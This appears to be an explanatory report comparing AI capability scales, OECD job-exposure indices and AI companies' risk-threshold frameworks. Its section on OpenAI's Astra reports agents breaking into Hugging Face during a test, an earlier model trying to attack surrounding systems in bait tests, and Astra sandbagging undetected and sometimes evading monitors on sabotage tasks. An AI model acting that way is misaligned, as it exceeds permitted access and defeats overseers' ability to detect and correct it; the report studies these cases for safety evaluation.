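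AI systems also need not reach the stages in order. Hobbs and colleagues note that by 2025 AI systems had already found improved algorithms for data centres, chip design and AI training. This contribution to invention arguably meets stage 4, even though agents at the time still tended to lose track of long tasks. Two people who agree on these facts could still disagree about the stage, because one might count the first system that manages a task of several days while the other waits until systems do so reliably. Bloomberg's account gave no success rate or set of tasks that would settle the matter. Stage 5 is the least clear, because organisations range from two-person bakeries to national railways.

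### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach milestones in AI research and beyond. In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026, every author expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

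The project has sometimes defined its milestones in detail. In *AI 2027*'s forecast from April 2025, a company has a "superhuman coder" if 5% of its computing power could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Two people with full access to the company could probably agree on whether it met this definition, but most people don't have that access. The update's main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. Newsroom America mentions a METR study from the same month, published only in heavily redacted form, which suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

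It is harder to verify that AI can replace the best researchers than that it speeds up coding, because a company might keep its researchers after AI could do their jobs, or dismiss them before it could. The exception for a slowdown could also be disputed. If the milestone hadn't arrived by the end of 2027 and a laboratory had delayed two models for safety reasons, the forecasters could say that the exception applied, and a critic could say that the delay was not substantial. "Virtually all tasks" is imprecise in the same way as "most cognitive tasks" in DeepMind's levels.

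### Shane Legg's odds

Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, forecasts what he calls "Minimal AGI", an AI that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. According to Digg, on 25 November 2026 he put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%.

Unlike most forecasters of AGI, Legg has also suggested how to tell when it has arrived. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described giving an AI a wide range of tests on which it would have to match human performance. People would then look for another cognitive task that a person could do and the AI could not. If they kept failing to find one, he would consider the AI an AGI for practical purposes.

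The search guards against a system that does well only on the chosen tests. It also makes the date hard to determine, because someone must decide how long to search and whether one odd failure counts. A critic who found that an AI misread analogue clocks could say that it had failed, while Legg might reply that a typical person has odd weaknesses too. DeepMind's later proposal to compare AI with a sample of people on ten faculties would narrow this disagreement, but Legg's forecast doesn't depend on that test.

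A forecaster can't be judged if people disagree about the outcome. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Legg's 65% forecast scores 0.12 if Minimal AGI arrives in time and 0.42 if it doesn't, so two judges who disagreed about whether it had arrived would also disagree about whether he had done better than answering 50%.

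### Forecasting a measurement instead

A forecast of a measured quantity avoids some of this. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In early March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 already made the prediction look much too conservative. The working week reported in November is at the top of the range.

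Cotra could recognise the mistake within two months because the forecast named a number that METR would publish. Anyone can check a forecast of METR's point estimate on METR's website. But that estimate is too uncertain to show whether a model's actual abilities had passed 24 hours, since the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours and contains Cotra's whole range.

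## Comparing AI levels with the demands of jobs

A forecast that AI will reach level 4 in problem solving can show which jobs would be affected only if we also know how much problem solving each job requires. The OECD's approach is to rate jobs on the same five levels as AI and subtract AI's level from the job's. This gap shows how far AI would have to improve on that scale to do what the job requires.

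The OECD illustrates this with a task from the O*NET database, adapting teaching methods and materials to students' varying needs and interests. Its tentative ratings for the task are level 5 in language, for giving clear instructions and feedback to learners of different abilities and backgrounds; level 4 in problem solving, for working out what stops a pupil or a group from understanding; and level 5 in social interaction, for building rapport and responding to emotional cues. The table compares these with AI's ratings for late 2024 and with "Progress Continues", the OECD's 2030 scenario in which AI keeps improving at its recent pace.

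| Scale | Task requires | AI in late 2024 | Gap | Gap in "Progress Continues" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Social interaction | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Problem solving | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In that scenario, AI could work out why a pupil is stuck but would still be worse than a teacher at explaining things and building rapport. The OECD expects partial matches like this to show which work people and AI could share, and full matches to show which work AI could take over.

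The OECD's project first tried a different method, according to Kalamova, an analyst on the project. In July 2022, 12 experts rated how well AI could carry out 13 tasks from various occupations. Two months later, the project had experts rate AI on the separate capabilities that each task required. Because AI and job demands are rated separately, only the AI ratings need updating when a new model appears. The demands of teaching, for example, change much more slowly than AI does.

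### The OECD's gap index

In May 2026 the OECD published its AI exposure measure, which applies this reasoning to about 900 occupations on all nine scales. In 2025 it had planned to have a sample of job experts rate what occupations and tasks require, and then to extend their ratings to tens of thousands of tasks using AI and statistics. The published measure covers whole occupations, and Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* lists task-level analysis as a possible extension.

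The measure gives each occupation a score on an AI Capability Gap index, and a lower score means that AI is closer to what the occupation requires. Digital Watch describes the score as a total. The simplest formula that fits this description adds up the shortfalls:

gap = max(0, r₁ − a₁) + … + max(0, r₉ − a₉)

where r is the level that the job requires on each scale and a is AI's level. The only AI ratings that the OECD had published by then were those of November 2024, so "current AI" in the index presumably means AI of that date.

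Here is the formula applied to a hotel receptionist, with invented requirements:

| Scale | Job requires | AI in late 2024 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Social interaction | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Problem solving | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Creativity | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Manipulation | 3 | 2 | 1 |
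| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **3** |

The gap counts only shortfalls because a surplus in one ability doesn't make up for a shortfall in another. Being able to compose a poem, for example, doesn't help a machine carry a suitcase. AI exceeds this job's requirements by two levels in creativity and one in knowledge. If those surpluses counted, they would cancel all three shortfalls and give a gap of zero.

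Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* gives the index for seven groups of occupations:

| Occupation group | Gap index |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Educational instruction | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

Billing clerks, file clerks, bookkeeping clerks and data entry keyers score at or near zero. Chief executives, judges, psychiatrists, firefighters and anaesthetists are among the occupations furthest from AI. If AI's cognitive abilities rose by one level, exposure would spread to computing, mathematics, business and finance, and to parts of management and the life sciences. Even the OECD's "Progress Slows" scenario includes a one-level rise on four of the seven cognitive scales by 2030.

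The differences between groups are small compared with the uncertainty in the ratings. If the index is a sum and uses the ratings of late 2024, a job that required level 5 on every scale would score 23. The furthest group scores 6.4, or about 0.7 of a level per scale. A one-level error on a single scale could therefore change the order of several groups. For example, AI's language rating was a borderline 3. If the OECD's experts had chosen 2, the gap for every job that requires level 3 or more in language, including the receptionist's, would be one point larger.

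Adding up gaps also assumes that a level in vision is worth the same as a level in social interaction, which nobody has shown.

### What a small gap can hide

Even a gap of zero doesn't mean that an employer can buy a system that does the job. No single system had all nine of the OECD's AI ratings, so the index compares a clerk with an imaginary combination of a chatbot, a logic program and a factory robot. Someone would have to build that combination and make it work reliably in an office. Low scores for production and food preparation likewise mean only that the levels those jobs require are close to AI's ratings, not that a robot could work in an ordinary restaurant kitchen.

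A total can also hide one large shortfall. The receptionist's gap of 3 consists of three shortfalls of one level, so a one-level advance on every scale would close it. If a counsellor's job also had a gap of 3, but all of it in social interaction, the same advance would leave AI two levels short. Employers and training agencies therefore need to know the gap on each of the nine scales. The OECD reports that some occupations are most exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robotics and machine vision. A data entry keyer and a warehouse worker whose jobs had the same total gap would need different retraining.

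Occupational averages also hide differences between workers. One bookkeeper may spend the day entering invoices, while another spends it persuading customers to pay overdue bills. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) uses survey data on the tasks that individual workers do, so two people with the same job title can get different exposure scores.

### Matching AI to work by importance

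The OECD compares levels that experts have assigned. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, instead estimate AI's abilities from test results and ask employees which abilities matter in their work. They start with 18 cognitive capabilities, including planning, working memory and theory of mind, each with levels of demand from 0 (not required) to 5 (very high). When writing the levels, they were guided by how many people could meet each demand, from most adults at level 1 to only a small minority at level 5, but they do not claim that the levels match particular shares of the population.

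The researchers adapted the ADeLe method to profile AI systems. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rated the demands of 19,535 questions from 22 benchmarks. The two models' ratings hardly agreed on attention or on prospective memory (remembering to do something later), so the researchers dropped both. They then merged the other 16 capabilities into eight, because questions that demanded one capability often demanded others.

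The researchers tested three Google models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three small OpenAI models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 nano and o4-mini). A statistical model estimated each system's abilities on a scale that they can compare with the demand levels. These are the averages for the six systems:

| Capability | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Semantic memory (knowledge of facts and concepts) | 5.6 |
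| Social cognition | 4.1 |
| Language | 4.0 |
| Integrating and controlling information | 3.7 |
| Episodic memory (memory for events) | 3.2 |
| Planning and simulating actions | 2.0 |
| Instrumental reasoning (how to use things to reach a goal) | 1.2 |
| Object permanence (keeping track of things out of sight) | 0.3 |

The high estimates are extrapolations, since no question reached level 5 on any of the merged capabilities and few reached level 4. The low estimates describe models without tools, and Prunty and colleagues point out that a program that monitors the background could in effect supply object permanence.

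For the work side, 410 employees in six fields, from warehousing to programming, each chose their five most important activities from a list of 18. For each activity, they designed a "robot helper" by dividing 100 points among the five capabilities it would need most. The suitability score is the average of a system's estimates, weighted by these points. Suppose employees give an activity a weight of 40% for semantic memory, 30% for language and 30% for planning. The average system then scores

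0.4 × 5.6 + 0.3 × 4.0 + 0.3 × 2.0 = 4.0

The score would be the same whether the activity required level 1 planning, such as booking a room, or level 4 planning, such as organising a product recall in five countries. The OECD's subtraction would show the difference. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that they measure importance rather than demand, so their scores can rank systems but can't give the probability that a system will succeed. Rating demand directly would require either a lot of employees' time or collections of real work tasks, which don't exist for most jobs.

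Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most suitable system for all 18 activities, with scores between 4.1 and 4.6. The four weakest systems scored between 1.7 and 3.4. The choice of system affected the score far more than the choice of activity, because employees gave most activities similar weights. The scores are therefore more useful to a company for choosing a model than for deciding which work to automate, which was the main purpose. When the researchers combined suitability with how important each activity was to employees, research, administration and data analysis came out as the best places to start.

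The weights may also be too low for object permanence, the capability on which the six systems scored lowest. Employees seldom chose it, probably because people use it without noticing. An average that gives it almost no weight will be too high for any activity that depends on it.

The study did not check its results against human performance, though the researchers plan to test human workers on the same questions. Prunty and colleagues tested their statistical model on 20 simulated systems whose abilities they knew, and the estimates correlated with the true values at 0.84 on average. But they used the same assumptions to generate the simulated answers and to analyse them, so the test shows that the calculation works if those assumptions hold, not whether they hold for real systems or people. The employees' weights are better supported, because workers recruited through companies and workers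 recruited online gave similar ones.

### Why exposure indices disagree

Economists have produced many other measures of which jobs AI could affect, and the results conflict. *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the UN's labour agency, the ILO, compares how seven of them correlate with wages. Frey and Osborne's 2017 index, based on experts' judgements of whole occupations, has a correlation of −0.56, so lower-paid jobs tend to be more exposed. The correlation is positive for Webb's index (0.27), which matches the wording of AI patents to job tasks. It is 0.42 for the index by Eloundou and colleagues, who used ChatGPT to judge whether AI could do a task as well as a person in half the time, and 0.54 for the index by Felten and colleagues, who combined progress in AI applications with the abilities each job uses.

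The studies disagree partly because they were done at different times. The experts in 2017 assumed that creative and social work would remain out of AI's reach. Each method also has its own bias. Patents don't show whether inventions are used, workers may misjudge technology they don't know, and language models' ratings may overstate what the models can do.

The OECD's results differ even from those of the newer indices. According to the ILO, education, business, finance, computing and mathematics are among the groups that consistently score as most exposed, but the OECD's index places education among the groups furthest from AI. GlobalCapital's *It’s time to get deadly serious about AI* reports that Microsoft's scores also put computing, mathematics, business and finance among the most exposed, whereas the OECD expects exposure to spread to those groups only if AI advances by a level.

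The methods explain much of this. Felten's index is high when a job relies heavily on abilities in which AI has progressed, whatever level the job requires. A teacher uses language all day, so a teacher's exposure is high. The OECD subtracts AI's level from the level the job requires, and a teacher's gap is large because teaching requires levels well above AI's. Both results can be right, because AI can help with much of a teacher's work and still be far from replacing the teacher. A ministry can use the first kind of index to estimate who will use AI and the second to estimate whose work AI could take over.

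### From exposure to employment

The OECD presents its index as a measure of potential exposure, not a prediction of automation or job loss. Actual effects also depend on adoption, cost, regulation, how firms organise work and what society wants. For tasks within an occupation, it proposes discussing with the people concerned whether AI should do a task, whether a suitable system exists or is on its way, and what would have to change for people to work alongside it. For example, a hospital may have to keep a doctor responsible for a diagnosis even if AI can diagnose equally well.

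Exposure indices also leave out wages. The ILO notes that a task can be technically easy to automate but not worth automating. An employer has little reason to replace a low-paid clerk with a system that costs more to run. The ILO adds that the indices assume today's lists of tasks, although past technologies mostly changed how people organised work rather than replacing tasks one by one.

Cheaper work can even increase employment. Suppose AI halves the labour needed for a medical scan. If lower prices lead patients to have 2.5 times as many scans, employment in scanning rises by 25%. If they have only 1.5 times as many, it falls by 25%. The gap index would be the same in both cases. According to Wealth Professional, Jeffrey Roach, chief economist at the US firm LPL Financial, sees this effect in payroll data from April 2026. Diagnostic imaging centres were hiring to meet rising demand, while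 demand for bookkeeping had fallen. One would expect the decline in bookkeeping from the OECD's index, but two occupations in one month's data are weak evidence, and ordinary accounting software could also have caused the decline.

Broader studies have not found that exposed occupations shrink. *Artificial Intelligence and Employment*, an OECD study from before ChatGPT, used Felten's measure in 23 countries and found no clear relationship between exposure and employment growth. Where computer use was high, more exposed occupations grew faster. In *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence*, a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, Karamanli (2026) also states that employment has grown in the occupations most exposed to AI. These findings don't show that AI caused the growth, or that the same occupations wouldn't have grown faster without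 it.

These findings also can't confirm or refute the OECD's gap index, because the indices differ on which occupations are the most exposed. As of early December 2026, no study appears to have compared the gap index itself with employment or with records of AI use. Records of use would be only a partial check. The OECD objects that Anthropic's Economic Index, which matches conversations with its Claude models to O*NET tasks, covers only chat, and so not the full range of abilities that jobs require. Employment figures would cover every occupation, but researchers would have to separate the effect of AI from earlier trends, such as the long decline of clerical work.

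## Risk thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

The OECD grades AI by how close it comes to human abilities and the demands of human work. AI companies also use levels based on how much harm a capability could enable. Each of these levels is a capability threshold, and when a model reaches one, the company is supposed to act, for instance by guarding the model more closely or delaying its release. A model that could write an international bestseller would be at the top of the OECD's creativity scale without crossing any of these thresholds, while a model that could break into well-protected computers might cross one even if it were poor at nearly everything else.

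### Three frameworks compared

Three leading developers publish risk thresholds: Anthropic in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Anthropic calls its policy voluntary, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, notes that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

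| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Misuse domains | Chemical and biological weapons | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation |
| Domains concerning AI itself | Automated research; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | AI self-improvement | AI research and misalignment |
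| Names of levels | A separate description for each threshold | High, Critical | Tracked, Critical |

The companies disagree about which risks their frameworks should cover. Google DeepMind has an exploratory level for manipulation, whereas OpenAI decided in 2025 to handle persuasion outside its framework, through rules on how models behave and how people may use them.

A model reaches Anthropic's first weapons threshold if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic commits to keeping or improving a set of protections, including filters on dangerous requests, limits on who may bypass those filters, and security controls.

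OpenAI uses the same two capability levels in every domain. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High as a capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as one that could open unprecedented new routes. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

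A model reaches Google DeepMind's critical level for cyber attacks if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Before releasing such a model, the company must judge the remaining risk acceptable, with the support of a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. The company also recommends how strongly developers should protect the model's weights from theft, and it sets alert thresholds designed to flag a model before it reaches the critical level.

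OpenAI's wording describes what the model does, which testers can check. Google DeepMind's describes a consequence, which also depends on how many attackers would use the model and how well defenders would respond, so two assessors could agree on every test result and still disagree about expected harm. If similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public, Google DeepMind may also conclude that releasing its own adds little risk, so a model it had judged unacceptable could later become acceptable without any change to the model. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the new tracked levels but criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

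### Where people remain the yardstick

Several thresholds depend on uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Suppose 10% of novices complete a harmless laboratory exercise without AI, 20% with last year's model and 25% with a new one. The new model's uplift is 15 percentage points compared with no AI, but five compared with last year's model. If each model were compared with its predecessor, a company could release many models that each added a little without any of them crossing the threshold. Google DeepMind avoids this by using a world without generative AI as its baseline. For its higher weapons threshold, Anthropic uses a world that has only the best models of 2023. Neither company specifies how large the uplift must be.

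A model meets that higher threshold if it lets a well-resourced team design and use a novel weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise need. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording concerned assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic called the May 2026 change a clarification. The new threshold is easier to picture but looks harder to meet, since a model could help such a team a great deal without replacing its specialist.

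For AI research, Anthropic and Google DeepMind define their thresholds by comparison with their own staff. Models would meet Anthropic's threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. Google DeepMind's automation level requires a model that can do the work of "any team of researchers at Google" working on AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. An AI system that could do all the researchers' work at three times the cost would satisfy Anthropic's cost condition but probably not Google DeepMind's. The word "any" is also ambiguous, because it could mean at least one team or every team, and automating one small team is much easier than automating every team.

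Anthropic's threshold can also be met if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly the main cause. This condition is demanding because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace, because research also needs computing power.

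Once models do much of the work, it is hard to rule out that they have reached such a threshold. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier threshold, the full automation of entry-level AI research, but added that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for AI research and novel weapons. Readers comparing verdicts from different months therefore have to check whether the threshold changed, as they do with the OECD's ratings.

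The UK government's AI Security Institute grades tasks directly by the human skill they require. Its cyber tasks range from technical beginner level, through apprentice and practitioner, to expert level, for people with about ten years' experience. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 stated that leading models completed about half of the apprentice-level tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. A model first completed an expert-level task in 2025. These grades don't oblige anyone to act, but they help to show who would gain from a model. A model that can do only apprentice-level work is useful to a beginner but adds little to what an expert can do. The figures are a year old, and cyber capabilities advanced quickly in 2026.

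### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

In December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk (Coulton, 2025). In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and six months later it had a candidate for Critical.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the critical level of cyber capability. The company had only a few days of internal test results and some expert assessments, but it paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also isolated the test environments and began monitoring Astra's reasoning whenever the model acted as an agent.

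When the OECD's experts doubted that o1 was reliable enough for level 3 in problem solving, they left its rating at 2. OpenAI, unsure about Astra, instead acted as if the model had reached the higher level. Both choices make sense, because overrating a model on a general scale misinforms readers, while wrongly clearing a dangerous one could help attackers or leave the company's own systems exposed.

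In July, OpenAI agents other than Astra broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company paused some training for two weeks because it needed stronger safeguards after Astra and the break-in. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. The company estimated that the new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

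OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the better evidence that the company had by 1 September. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but the result was hard to interpret because the flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, a component of web browsers. Astra did far better than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

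OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The threshold requires success against "many" critical systems, but the public account describes only a few targets, so a stricter assessor might have asked for more evidence. However, waiting for certainty would have defeated the threshold's purpose, and OpenAI may have had unpublished evidence.

Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. The company can release a model rated Critical if it believes its safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests and added monitors that could stop unauthorised actions. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. But attackers can try repeatedly.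 If ten attempts were independent and no other safeguard worked, there would be a 59% chance that at least one would succeed. OpenAI therefore also relies on filters and on action against suspicious accounts.

OpenAI also used bait to test whether Astra would attack surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. Sol tried to in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it did so undetected, and it could sometimes evade the monitors during sabotage tasks. The tests therefore gave good evidence that Astra was less inclined than Sol to misbehave, but they did not show that any misbehavior would be detected.

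By this stage the decision depended less on Astra's capability than on whether the safeguards were good enough, and the framework is weaker on that question. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post from April 2025, objected that the framework did not commit the company to any level of assurance and that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI worked out much of that response during the summer of 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published that September, went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

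### From promises to pause to published plans

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, tied each capability level to a set of protections. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The commitment applied regardless of what other companies did.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The difference is largest for automated AI research. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of AI development and published risk reports with outside review. For the industry, it recommends that a developer make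 a strong argument that neither attackers backed by leading states nor the developer's own chief executive could steal the model or misuse it to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic therefore promises to follow its recommendations in some situations where it can be confident that relevant competitors are doing the same. It also stresses that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

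A conditional promise to pause works only if companies can check on each other. If two developers each promise to pause once they are confident that the other has paused, but neither can see inside the other's data centres, both will continue as they would have without the promise. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It gave up a firm commitment because of a prediction about its rivals, whose actions depend partly on Anthropic's own pace. But a promise that a company no longer expects to keep protects nobody, and withdrawing it openly at least lets outsiders adjust.

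In November 2026, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the February decision. At about the same time, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. Activating a safeguard does not resolve the critics' objection that the policy no longer obliges the company to stop.

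Google DeepMind's framework contains similar reasoning. It recommends very strong security for models that can fully automate AI research, but emphasises that the whole field must adopt it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated comparison, lists eight companies with conditions for halting development, including all three discussed here. This count can mislead because, as Anthropic's rewrite shows, a policy may mention pausing without promising to do it. OpenAI's two-week pause shows that a company will sometimes stop to repair its own security, but it is much weaker evidence that a company would stop for a year while its competitors carried on.

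### Precision at one point, or coverage of a range

To tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, a company needs accurate measurement at that threshold and almost nowhere else. A general scale requires different tests, because it has to distinguish weak, middling and strong systems in every domain.

In item response theory, a question is most informative about a model that has an even chance of answering it correctly. The information it provides is P × (1 − P), where P is the chance of success, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. With 90 questions as hard as the threshold, testers could place a model near the threshold to within about 0.4 units of ability (with 95% confidence). If they spread the same 90 questions evenly over nine domains and five levels one unit apart, each domain would have ten questions,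 and the margin in each domain would be about 1.5 units for a model in the middle of the range.

Models far from the threshold fail or pass nearly every question on the concentrated test, so it can't show how far below or above the threshold they are. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench had this problem. A company that wants early warning therefore also needs some questions below the threshold, and needs to add harder ones when models start to pass them all.

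Thresholds must also be worded precisely if they are to be measured precisely. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments reassess their plans when they see concrete signs, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. The first sign is easier to check than "additional expected harm", but checking the second requires an agreed way to measure the amount of research.

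A model can cross a risk threshold with low levels elsewhere because a person can supply what it lacks. On the OECD's gap index, AI matches a job only if it meets the requirement on all nine scales. For misuse, each requirement r can be met by either the person's ability h or the AI's ability a, so the condition for every ability is

max(h, a) ≥ r

Suppose a harmful project requires level 4 in specialist knowledge, level 3 in planning and level 3 in manual skill. A person with levels 1, 3 and 3 lacks only the knowledge. A model with levels 4, 1 and 1 has an average level of 2 and could not do the project alone, but the person and this model together meet every requirement. A model with level 3 in all three abilities has a higher average, but a person working with it would still lack the required specialist knowledge.

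An overall score can therefore miss the change a safety team is looking for. If a model at level 1 in ten domains rose to level 5 in one of them, its average would rise only from 1 to 1.4. The AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues might not change at all, because it leaves out the specialised professional knowledge on which some of these thresholds depend.

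## Why the scales disagree, and whether human scales fit AI

A model can be near the top of one scale and near the bottom of another. The table places similar models on four scales. The ADeLe figures come from Burden and colleagues, and the second rating comes from the OECD's overview.

| Scale | System rated | Result | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe, mean of four domains | GPT-4o | 3.90 (the top band is 5+) | Half the questions at that level |
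| ADeLe, mean of four domains | o1 | 5.33 | Half the questions at that level |
| OECD, problem solving | Best AI of November 2024, with the o1 preview considered | Level 2 of 5 | Most aspects of the level, "consistently and reliably" |
| AGI score based on CHC theory | GPT-4 | 27% | Passing set thresholds on many tests |
| DeepMind's levels of AGI | ChatGPT in September 2023 | Level 1 of 5, "Emerging AGI" | Reaching the level on most cognitive tasks |

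The model versions explain some of this. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in September 2023, and both are older than GPT-4o. On ADeLe, GPT-3.5 Turbo averages 2.30, 1.6 levels below GPT-4o. But versions can't explain the results for o1, which scored above 5 on ADeLe, while the OECD's experts judged its preview, released a few months earlier, too brittle for level 3.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares DeepMind's levels, the CHC-based score and a third definition based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. It concludes that these are "three quantities" rather than three estimates of the same one. A phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and how much help and effort each side may use. The scales in the table settle these questions differently. They also measure different things. ADeLe's questions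 are already well formed, whereas the OECD gives much of its credit for turning a messy situation into a well-formed problem.

### How much success is enough

The required success rate alone can move a model by two levels. Here are invented results for two models:

| Demand level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96% | 90% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Model B | Over 99% | 96% | 75% | 25% | 4% |

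Under ADeLe's 50% rule, A's level is 4.0 and B's is 3.5. If the rule required 90%, A would fall to 2.0 and B to 2.5, so B would now be the more capable model. On a logistic curve, the level at 90% is

θ − 2.2 / k

where θ is the level at 50% and k is the steepness of the curve (1.1 for A and 2.2 for B). The flatter the curve, the more levels a model loses under the stricter rule.

Zhou and colleagues found steep curves for attention and flatter ones for knowledge of the social sciences. A 90% rule would therefore lower a model's level in social science more than its level in attention, which would change the shape of its profile.

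A model can average 90% without being reliable. Two models could both have that average if one always failed the same tenth of the questions and the other failed each question a tenth of the time. Kelly and colleagues built *Humanity's First Exam* to distinguish reliability from average accuracy. Its 544 prompts form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants, which might change the names or the layout of a picture. Each model attempted every prompt six times. The researchers used the results to calculate the chance that a model would succeed on all 16 attempts if it tried each of a family's four prompts four times.

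| Model | One attempt | All 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Astra and Opus differ by less than seven points when scored on one attempt, but by 29 when all 16 attempts must succeed. Almost every model succeeded at least once in every family, so a rule that required only one success would barely distinguish the models.

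If Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of being right on every attempt, it would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time. It does better because its failures are concentrated on a few prompts that it nearly always gets wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed every time and half from erratic results. Users who know that a model can't read a certain kind of chart can avoid giving it those charts, but they have no similar way to avoid erratic errors.

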